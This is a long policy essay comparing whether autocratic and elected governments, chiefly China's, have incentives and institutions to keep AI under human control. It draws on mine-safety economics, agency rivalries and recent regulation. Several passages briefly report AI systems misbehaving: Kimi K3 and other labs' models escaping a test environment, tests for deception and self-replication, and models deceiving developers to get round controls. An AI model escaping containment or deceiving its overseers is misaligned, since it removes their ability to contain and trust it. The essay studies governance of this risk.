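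Chinese people can sometimes criticise AI policy openly. *Taipei Times* reported in 2025 that data centres stood unused across China because local governments had raced to please Beijing. The Jamestown Foundation describes open warnings about wasteful building, and reports that People's Daily told local governments in a commentary not to copy each other. But Lawfare reports that state media attacked Lao Dongyan, a law professor who had criticised state surveillance, and that such reprisals have made this kind of criticism rare. Beijing is therefore likely to hear about wasted money sooner than about faults in the AI that its security services use.

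An autocrat's best alternative source of information about AI risks may be foreign. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in, which a dictator's engineers can read as easily as anyone else. Just as Yang's AI improved when it learned from uncensored posts, autocrats can learn about the dangers of AI from countries where people are free to describe them. But a ruler can dismiss a foreign warning as a trick to slow him down, and Beijing has already called some American warnings fearmongering.

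### How much underestimation cancels the autocrat's advantage

In the model, a decision-maker's caution depends on the product of his stakes, his patience and the share of the risk he sees. The autocrat loses his advantage when this product falls to his rival's level. The table gives the share of the true risk he must see to be as safe as each rival. It uses the numbers from the worked example, except that the second row halves the autocrat's stakes, the third uses the chances of still being in office after three years, and the last gives everyone a stake of 1000.

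| Case | Elected leader who sees all the risk | Elected leader who sees half | Company that sees four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat in the worked example | 12.5% | 6.3% | 6% |
| Autocrat who expects a comfortable exile | 25% | 12.5% | 12% |
| Average autocrat, danger three years away | 16% | 8% | 8.5% |
| Failure means extinction | 62.5% | 31% | 60% |

If the elected leader is also badly informed, the autocrat can underestimate the risk by more and still have the stronger incentive to keep AI controllable. If the danger is extinction, he can underestimate it only slightly before he loses that stronger incentive, because elected leaders and company heads have as much to lose as he does.

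Errors also multiply. If a ruler's ministers report only 13% of the risk to him, and he then makes the mistake about the off-switch, he perceives only 1.3% of it. The autocrat in the worked example already spends nothing on control at 2.5%, so at 1.3% he leaves the full 10% risk in place.

A ruler may also become less informed about the risk as his stakes rise. Suppose a ruler with a stake of 1000 sees 20% of the risk and leaves a 1.25% risk in place. He then becomes more repressive, which doubles what he would lose if he fell but frightens his advisers so much that he sees only 8% of the risk. The risk he leaves in place rises to about 1.6%.

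## Whether a ruler's wishes reach the agencies and firms that build AI

Even a ruler who believes every warning about AI needs ministries, local officials, company managers and engineers to carry out the precautions or pay for them. Most of these people would lose much less than he would if control failed. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, here the ruler, depends on agents whose interests differ from his and whose work he can't fully observe.

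Suppose the clear-sighted autocrat of the worked example leaves spending on control to the head of a state AI project. If a disaster happened, there is only a 30% chance that the project head would still be in his post and take the blame. That would end his career, which he counts as a loss of 100. The autocrat would have bought 7.4 units of control and left a 0.25% risk of disaster. The project head buys 0.8 units and leaves a 6.7% risk, which is higher than the AI company's 4.2%.

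The autocrat could threaten the project head with something worse than dismissal, but harsher punishment also gives people more reason to hide faults. The autocrat could instead help pay for the precautions. If the treasury covered nine tenths of the cost of each unit of precaution, the project head would buy 5.4 units and the risk would fall to 0.67%, the same as if the punishment were ten times as severe. But the autocrat would have to know that the money was spent on control and not on a faster model.

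Nobody has measured this problem for AI, but economists have measured it at Chinese coal mines, chemical plants and building sites. The central government wanted fewer deaths there but relied on local officials who also wanted growth, tax revenue and sometimes bribes.

### When the provinces took over the mines

In March 1998 Beijing handed the management and safety supervision of its most important state coal mines to provincial governments because the mines were losing money. It took safety supervision back in February 2001. In *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, Jia and Nie (2011) used these changes to test what happens when the people who supervise safety also profit from output, comparing death rates in 22 provinces between 1995 and 2005. On average, about 2.5 miners died per million tonnes of coal. The rate was higher by about half that average while the provinces supervised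 safety.

Jia and Nie's explanation is collusion. A mine owner who wants to use a cheap but dangerous method needs local officials to allow it. The officials gain through taxes and bribes, and both sides gamble that no accident will come to light. In 2001, after a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan county, local officials helped the mine's owner hide the disaster. The head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan (about $400,000) in bribes over the previous two years.

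Illegal deals require trust, which comes more easily between people who have known each other a long time, so Jia and Nie checked where each province's vice-governor for safety was born. During the three years of provincial control, death rates were about twice as high in provinces where he was a native. In the other years, his birthplace made no clear difference. Death rates were also lower where more newspapers circulated, although circulation is only a rough measure of how likely the press was to expose an accident.

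The provinces had control for only three years, and other things may have changed at the same time. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), says only that decentralisation is correlated with the rise in deaths. But the comparison between native and outside vice-governors is harder to explain in any other way. That comparison is also relevant to AI, because a Chinese city that has subsidised an AI company and hopes for tax revenue from it is in much the same position as a province that has just acquired a coal mine.

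### Companies with friends in government

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied 276 listed Chinese companies in mining, metals, oil, chemicals and construction from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its city, or had held a government post of equal or higher rank. Workers at connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at unconnected ones. Individual companies also had more deaths when they employed such an executive, so the difference isn't just due to dangerous companies hiring former officials.

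Inspectors seem to have left connected companies alone until somebody died. Fisman and Wang searched the press for major safety violations. In years without a death, they found none at connected companies, while the rate at comparable unconnected companies was just under 5%. In years with a fatal accident, the two groups had the same rate. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, connected companies' shares fell by as much as 9% relative to unconnected companies' shares, probably because investors expected the protection to end.

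Press reports record inspections imperfectly, and companies don't choose their executives at random. But if the finding is right, it is bad news for AI control. A ruler can tolerate protection that lasts until the first fatal accident when that accident kills a dozen workers, but it is much more dangerous for him if the first serious accident could remove him from power.

### Death ceilings

Since 2004, China's central government has given each province a yearly "death ceiling" for accidents, which the province divides among its cities. In 2005, provinces began adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules, under which officials who exceeded their ceiling could not be promoted. By mid-2014, 20 of the 31 provincial governments had adopted them. Fisman and Wang find that death rates fell in provinces that adopted these rules, mainly at politically connected companies. Officials were apparently willing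 to enforce safety standards even at a company tied to a former mayor once their own careers depended on it.

In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Fisman and Wang found that reported deaths bunched just below the ceilings, with far fewer provinces just above them. Accident deaths wouldn't naturally cluster below an official limit, so some officials were probably also hiding deaths or moving them into another category. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised governments to expect safety inspectors both to make workplaces safer and to manipulate the measure of their performance.

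Even so, Chinese mines became far safer. Coal-mining accidents killed a record 6,995 people in 2002 (Caixin Global, 2021) and 225 in 2020 by the official count, which roughly matches China Labour Bulletin's own (*China trumpets new coal mine safety achievements in 2020*, 2021). Wright's *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (2021) concludes that false reporting almost certainly can't account for the improvement. Economic development and labour-market changes helped, but Wright considers the state's commitment central to how fast and how far safety improved.

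China's mine safety campaign is the best evidence that an autocracy can get its safety wishes carried out at the bottom of the hierarchy. The campaign took many years and drastic measures, and other orders can still override safety. The journalist Hou reports that China closed or changed the status of 90% of its small independent pits, but that some provinces pressed mines to keep up supplies, and many mines ran near full capacity despite lax safety.

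On 22 May 2026 a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi province killed at least 82 people. The county's Party chief, Zhao Yongjin, had inspected the mine a few months earlier, according to Zhang's *In China's coal country, party chief called to account* (2026). Zhang and Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026) report that Zhao and three county safety officials were under investigation by 7 June. In July, investigators were also looking into two members of the national regulator's Shanxi office over a deadly mine explosion, according to People's Daily's *Investigan a dos funcionarios tras explosión mortal en mina de carbón* (2026).

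Beijing would find it harder to repeat this success with AI. It could count dead miners every year, and thousands of deaths gave it many chances to learn which measures worked. There is no similar measure of how close AI systems have come to escaping control. A ceiling on AI incidents would also be easier to cheat than one on mine deaths, because a miner's family knows he has died, but only a few engineers may know that an AI incident has happened.

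### Who wants what from AI in China

Several powerful bodies share responsibility for AI in China, and they want different things from it.

| Body | Main job | What it mainly wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of State Security | Catching spies and protecting the Party | No subversion, leaks or foreign access |
| Cyberspace Administration | Policing the internet | No forbidden content, and more recently no runaway agents |
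| National Development and Reform Commission | Planning the economy | Rapid adoption of AI |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promoting industry | AI in factories, strong Chinese suppliers |
| Local governments | Growth and investment in their area | New companies and projects |

Even the two bodies that favor control care mostly about who uses AI and what content it produces. The state security minister's essay of September 2026, for example, dealt mainly with threats from hostile people rather than from AI escaping human control.

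Influence over AI policy has shifted between Chinese agencies as the economy has changed. According to Singer and Sheehan, the Cyberspace Administration dominated AI policy between 2020 and 2022, when growth looked strong and many officials believed China had caught up with the United States. The planning commission gained influence after ChatGPT appeared and the economy slowed. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and of everything their models wrote, which no developer could have done. Scholars objected publicly, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was milder. The planning commission signed it second, ahead of five other ministries and agencies, and the order of signing affects budgets and careers.

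The clearest instructions local officials now have are about speed. The "AI+" programme aims to put AI into manufacturing, science, public services and most other parts of the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of more than 70% adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The planning commission coordinates the work. In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls AI+ China's biggest AI policy of recent years. Provinces have added their own goals. Liaoning, in the north-east, aims for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

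Local officials therefore have a target percentage and a deadline for AI adoption, but no equivalent target for keeping AI under control. The death ceilings suggest that officials will work hard on whatever their superiors count, and that they will exaggerate their results. Exaggeration may be a good thing here, because a city that reports an unused chatbot as a success wastes money but doesn't hand control of anything to AI. The danger comes from officials who actually meet the adoption target by connecting AI agents to power grids, hospitals and payment systems before anyone has tested the agents properly.

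Rivalry between the agencies could help the ruler learn about dangers. The security ministry would probably be glad to tell Xi Jinping that a programme the planning commission favours was dangerous. But it is most likely to find the dangers it already looks for, such as foreign spies.

### Why developers fear the censor more than a catastrophe

A Chinese company must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration before it can offer a chatbot to the public. According to Singer and Sheehan, specialised teams check how models answer politically sensitive questions, and 238 generative AI services filed with the regulator in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Every such company faces this test before launch, and one that fails bears all the consequences itself, which may include a delay while its competitors go ahead.

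A loss of control is unlikely in any given year, may never happen, and would mostly hurt people other than the developer. Suppose that skimping on political tests gives a developer a 20% chance of a delay costing 50 million yuan, for an expected loss of 10 million. Suppose also that skimping on tests for loss of control adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that destroys the company, which is worth 10 billion yuan. That expected loss is only 1 million, so the developer has ten times as much financial reason to be thorough with the political tests.

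Political slips may matter less to the Party than they used to. Singer and Sheehan note that a chatbot's answer about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions. But a developer doesn't know in advance which slips an inspector will overlook.

Chinese companies do discuss more serious dangers. Around the time of DeepSeek-R1's release in early 2025, sixteen of them announced safety commitments much like those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul in May 2024. But few had published safety test results by the middle of 2025. The most detailed Chinese work came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which in July 2025 published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as deception and self-replication. It concluded that none of the models had crossed the lab's red lines.

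The same month, the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies on safety and gave the two Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Zhipu, an F. Anthropic did best, with a C+. The institute acknowledged that its method rewards voluntary disclosure, which is less common in Chinese business, so the grades may reflect what companies publish more than what they do. However, outsiders can't check unpublished tests, and a ruler can't either unless officials ask for them.

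Another reason for doing little is the expectation that others will do the work. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers, expect American companies to deal with the hard problems of alignment and security, and think they can use the solutions. This is partly reasonable, since American companies publish much of their safety research. But a developer still has to apply a published method to its own model and check that it worked, and the plan fails if the American companies don't solve the problems in time.

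### Kimi K3

In July 2026, Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, showed its new model Kimi K3 at the Shanghai AI conference where Xi declared that AI should always remain under human control. The model was good enough at hacking to interest foreign governments, and on 23 July British and American government institutes published a joint study of its abilities, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

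Two weeks later, the US cybersecurity company Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment the British institute had developed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) adds that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in similar breaches.

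The incident therefore doesn't show that Chinese models are harder to control than American ones, and a weak test environment may be partly to blame. But it does suggest that Xi's wish had not yet led to a model that stayed inside its test environment. A foreign company was able to publicize the problem because Moonshot makes Kimi K3 openly available, so researchers abroad can test it without asking Moonshot or Beijing.

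Releasing a model openly also weakens a ruler's control over it. Beijing could order Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3 from its website, but neither could delete every copy already downloaded. A ruler who wants to stop a dangerous open model from spreading has to act before the company releases it, when he depends most on the company's own account of its tests.

### How quickly the Party can stop a company

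The Party can move very fast against a company once it decides to. In November 2020, regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, that of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to begin. They opened a monopoly investigation into Alibaba that December and fined it $2.8 billion in April 2021. When the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York that summer, regulators began investigating it within days and removed its app from Chinese app stores. State bodies took seats on some companies' boards. The government also wiped out most of the for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars.

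An American court takes much longer. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. In August 2024 the judge ruled that Google had broken the law, and in September 2025 he decided on remedies. If an AI system had to be stopped within a week, a government with China's powers would have an obvious advantage.

The Party can also supervise a company closely when it wants to. According to Singer and Sheehan, officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screened people who wanted to invest in DeepSeek and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. A government able to do this could probably place safety inspectors in the same offices. The Cyberspace Administration already has a registration system and staff who have dealt with AI developers for years, so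 it could add tests for loss of control to the existing content tests. In May 2026 it took a step in this direction with joint guidelines that require developers of AI agents to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour.

But the technology crackdown dealt with things that leaders could see for themselves, such as a share sale, a dominant market position or a billionaire's speech. Only people with access to a model can find out whether it hides its actions from its operators. An order to stop is also much easier to enforce than an order to be careful. An official can see whether Didi's app is still in the app store, but not whether an engineer ran a test thoroughly. Under the crackdown's own rules, platforms added a button for turning off recommendations, but nobody could enforce a requirement to "actively transmit positive energy".

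China's current rules leave much of the checking to the companies. The Straits Times reports that the standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but that Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, a measure Anthropic advocates. An assessor who hopes the developer will hire him again has some reason to be lenient.

The threat of a crackdown may even discourage voluntary caution. Singer and Sheehan think that Chinese companies, which once had wide latitude to set their own frontier safety policies, may now hesitate to depart from what they take to be the Party's unspoken preferences. A company that announced it was delaying a model for safety would risk looking unpatriotic if the Party wanted China to catch up. If Xi plainly asked for such delays, the same fear would make companies obey him.

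### How well elected governments and boards do

American coal mines show what democratic safety regulation can achieve. In 2007 they produced nearly half as much coal as China's, with 34 deaths compared with at least 3,598. Part of the difference comes from machinery and from open-cast mining, which is safer than working underground. The United States took far longer than China to reduce deaths. American coal mining deaths peaked at 3,242 in 1907 and didn't fall below 100 a year until the 1980s. China achieved a similar fall in less than two decades, though it could copy methods already developed elsewhere.

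Elected governments also have trouble controlling their agents. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX airliner. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about flight-control software. That software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did.

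Democracies have more people who can check the regulator. After the crashes, victims' families sued, a congressional committee published Boeing's internal messages, and in December 2020 Congress passed a law to protect employees who do certification work from pressure by their managers. Jia and Nie found lower death rates where newspapers were common, which suggests that this kind of exposure also helps in an autocracy, if the ruler allows it. But exposure doesn't prevent every failure. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it.

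For AI, elected governments have made even less use of their powers. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A Chinese developer that fails a political test can lose the right to offer its product, so the Party currently has more control over what chatbots say than California has over whether they are safe.

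A company's board is much closer to the engineers than any government is, but it meets only a few times a year and hears mostly from the executives it is supposed to supervise. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the two 737 MAX crashes. In 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders sue the directors for failing to oversee safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

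Even a chief executive's promises aren't always carried out, though he has the most direct control over the company. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported the following May that the team responsible had never received close to that share, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded it.

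## What governments have said and done about loss of control

Governments have made many promises about AI control, but most of them, like OpenAI's promise of computing power, were easy to make. Better evidence that a government takes loss of control seriously would be binding rules for developers, money for testing and research, powers to stop a dangerous system, or a decision to give up some capability for the sake of control. Giving up capability would be the most convincing, because a government that didn't see the danger would have little reason to do it.

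Suppose there is a 50% chance that a ruler fears losing control of AI. If he does, there is a 90% chance that he will give a speech about human control, but even if he doesn't, the chance is 60%, because such speeches are popular abroad. The speech should raise the estimate only to 60%. Now suppose that 30% of rulers who fear losing control would hold back a useful system, but only 3% of those who don't. If he holds one back, the estimate should rise from 50% to 91%. If he doesn't, it should fall only to 42%, because most rulers who fear losing control wouldn't hold one back either.

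### What Beijing has published

The Straits Times reports that China's Cyberspace Administration oversaw a safety framework in September 2024 that did not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. The expanded version of September 2025 added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. A commentary on the regulator's website linked the principle to human survival. Western safety researchers have much the same fears. Both versions of the framework are advisory, so developers can ignore them without breaking the law.

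The May 2026 guidelines are more practical. Under them, developers should detect and block misbehaviour by AI agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software flaws. Any customer would want most of these protections from an agent that handles their bank account, so a regulator could ask for them without believing that AI might ever threaten the state. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, also commits the state to monitoring AI risks, but only in general terms.

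The highest-level statement came in July 2026, in Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. He also wanted governments to keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, China specialist Rebecca Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She doubts it shows that he worries about the same flaws in AI models as Western safety researchers do.

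Xi's concrete promises in the speech were about spreading AI. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and promised to help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system, but gave no figure for research on control. He also encouraged open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Beijing isn't ready to abandon open source because it hopes other countries will come to depend on Chinese technology, but she expects more pre-release tests and stricter rules on what companies can release.

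Arcesati notes press reports of possible limits on access to Chinese open models, and says it is unclear whether the motive is safety or fear of leaking technology. Such limits could be the first real sign of capability being given up for control, depending on what they restricted. A government worried about leaks would keep a model from foreigners but let Chinese companies use it freely, whereas one worried about losing control of the model would also restrict its use at home.

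### An essay on human survival

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay on AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. It warns in unusually blunt terms that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop unintended goals during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival. An article in *Qiushi* carries more weight than a scientist's opinion because officials read the journal to find out what the leadership thinks.

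The warning is one sentence in a long essay that spends much more space on the gap between rich and poor countries, export controls, and international bodies that don't work well together. The essay advises starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. That is sensible diplomacy but an odd place to start if human survival is at stake. The essay also asks other countries to respect each state's right to choose how it governs AI, which would make it harder for anyone to check whether China had its models under control.

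Beijing has given up AI capability for the sake of security at least once. In September 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly told big technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, even though Chinese developers were short of computing power. Beijing wanted to depend less on American suppliers and to help Chinese ones. So China's leaders will accept slower progress to avoid a danger they believe in, but the danger here was American power over China.

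### Who rejected the slowdown

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

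Beijing's rejection of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposal is weaker evidence against Chinese caution than it looks. Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei also wanted the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China to stay ahead. Any government would object to a plan that required it to slow down and remain behind. Nobody had made Beijing a fairer offer, so we don't know whether it would have rejected one too.

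Two weeks earlier, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had set out terms of its own. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account demanded that, before any serious talks, Washington prove American AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. The request is reasonable, but China gives up nothing by making it. Letting foreigners check the audits of Chinese developers would have been a much stronger signal.

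American leaders also rejected the slowdown. Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its lead under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026) cites Johnson's remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times article that treats both American camps as attempts to contain China. Both governments rejected the slowdown and gave the other country as a reason, so their responses don't show a difference between the autocracy and the democracy.

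### Trump and Xi in Washington and Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met later that month at the White House. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control, while Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that they restated these positions in Shenzhen in November, when Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

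These meetings alone are weak evidence that autocrats care more about control, because Trump leads the country that is ahead in AI and Xi leads the one that would gain most if the leading country had to slow down. Trump's position also isn't purely hostile to safety. His administration's July 2025 AI plan recommended government research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work.

In one of the two agreements the meetings produced, the American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes it as part of a summit without major breakthroughs. The channel is easy to create but could be hard to use honestly, because a government would have to admit that its own country's AI had gone wrong. If Beijing used it to report an accident that foreigners hadn't noticed,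 that would be good evidence that it is less secretive than communist states were at the time of Chernobyl.

The other agreement concerns weapons. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said after the Shenzhen meeting that both presidents wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Depending on what counts as involvement, that could mean giving up a lot of speed in battle or almost none. If an AI system proposes 1,000 targets a day, an officer who spends 30 seconds on each can be involved in every decision and approve them all in a little over eight hours. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

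### Rules in Europe and the American states

The European Union has the strongest binding rules on loss of control. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which explicitly covers loss of control and sets a five-day deadline for reporting that a model has copied itself out of their systems.

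In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, or 3,000 times California's maximum for a single violation. One serious gap is that the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it largely does not apply to a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

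Since January 2026, California's law SB 53 has required large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also report dangerous incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

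But California can't stop a company from releasing a model. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. From January 2027, the act will mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

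The federal government has been trying to get rid of even these laws. After the Senate refused in July 2025 to ban state AI laws, Trump signed an order that December telling the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge them in court. The order also threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with burdensome rules. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the White House has also asked Congress to override them. California and the federal government therefore have opposing policies, although both have elected leaders and operate under the same constitution.

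The EU has also gone without some AI products for a time. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month in 2023, and Meta held back some models from Europe in 2024. Both cases were mainly about personal data. They show that an elected government can stop an AI product quickly when it has the legal power, but they don't show that any government has done so for fear of losing control of AI.

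### Burnham's line in the sand

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a statement at least as strong as Xi's. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his view that the world is near a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Burnham wants governments to agree on four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
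- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and will lead a new cabinet committee on AI.

Burnham was reacting to a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. In the transcript published in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham quotes the institute's warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The institute stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham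 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

This is the kind of bad news that supposedly fails to reach dictators. The institute sent its letter on a Sunday. The next day, Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee and promised to publish it that afternoon. A similar letter may exist in Beijing, but outsiders wouldn't know about it.

The Burnham government's latest budget also put £500 million into testing advanced AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. Much of that will pay for ordinary computer security, so new spending on keeping AI under control will be well below the full amount.

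The weak point in Burnham's approach is that he has asked AI companies to be open, and offered them the institute's help, but hasn't proposed to force them. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had kept its latest model from the institute. If that is right, a company can deny Britain access to the most dangerous models whenever it chooses. The binding rules in Burnham's announcement apply to potential victims of cyberattacks, such as energy and water companies, which would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

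The timing suggests that a visible cyberattack the week before mattered as much as the long-term danger. The attack, probably carried out with AI tools, hit the ministry that pays pensions and benefits. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. An elected leader would be expected to respond to such an attack, and he has linked the more remote danger of loss of control to it.

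### Russia and the United Arab Emirates

Vladimir Putin's example suggests that personal vulnerability is not enough to make a ruler cautious about AI. He runs a personalist regime, is fighting a war and faced an armed mutiny in 2023. Yet his best-known remark about AI, from 2017, is that whoever leads in it will rule the world, which is close to Trump's view. In 2023 he complained that Western models ignored Russian culture, and he later warned against depending on foreign AI. These concerns, much like those of China's security minister, are about other countries' AI.

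Russian companies have signed an AI ethics code that calls for human oversight, but signing was voluntary. In December 2024 Russia, Belarus and North Korea cast the only three votes against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 countries supported. Russia uses drones heavily in Ukraine and doesn't want limits on them. DW reports that Russia has joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 28 other countries. Russia didn't visibly have to give up anything to join. But no Russian company builds models near the frontier, so Putin may think loss of control is a problem for others to solve.

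The United Arab Emirates is a better test of the idea that monarchies look far ahead, since its ruling families expect to govern for generations. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union and 27 other countries, including China and the United States. The signatories acknowledged that advanced AI might escape people's control. In 2024 two Emirati developers, the state-linked G42 and the government-funded Technology Innovation Institute, made the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

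Those statements are better than Russia's, but the UAE's biggest commitments are to more AI. In May 2025 it announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that may eventually use five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. A month later the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies from January 2026. This may be mostly for show, and the system has no vote. Still, Yuval Noah Harari feared an AI adviser that shapes what the ruler sees, and a ruler who shared that fear would be unlikely to publicise appointing one.

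### The record side by side

| Government | Binding rules on loss of control | Money for control | Power to stop a system | Capability given up for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | General duties in law, guidelines for agents | Some testing at state-backed laboratories, total unclear | Very strong, used so far mainly over content, data and market power | No clear case |
| Russia | Weak, mainly a voluntary code | Unclear | Strong over companies in Russia | No clear case |
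| United Arab Emirates | Weak, mainly principles and company promises | Unclear | Strong over state-linked companies | No clear case |
| European Union | Strong for models on the market | Staff to supervise developers | Can order a developer to withdraw a model | No clear case, though privacy rules have delayed products |
| United States, federal | Weak | Small testing centre, some research | Export controls and purchasing, no general power over releases | No clear case |
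| California and New York | Moderate: safety plans and incident reports | Small | None over releases | No clear case |
| Britain | Weak for AI developers | Part of £500 million, plus part of an earlier £200 million | Weak | No clear case |

Elected governments are ahead of autocracies on binding rules, mainly because of the EU. China would probably be the quickest to stop a system once its leaders had decided to. Britain has announced the largest identifiable sum of money, but secrecy makes the autocracies' funding hard to compare. Elected governments and autocracies rank equally on the measure in the last column, which is the most informative.

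The table understates secret precautions. A government that tightly restricted a military AI system might keep that secret, and an autocracy could hide it more easily. But a government that wanted its rivals to be careful too would have a good reason to show them what it was giving up.

### Too few cases and too many motives

Only two of these governments, the American and the Chinese, have authority over several of the companies near the frontier. Even if the type of government made no difference, there would be an even chance of the autocracy sounding more cautious than the democracy. Adding more countries to the comparison is of limited help, because most have no dangerous models to restrain.

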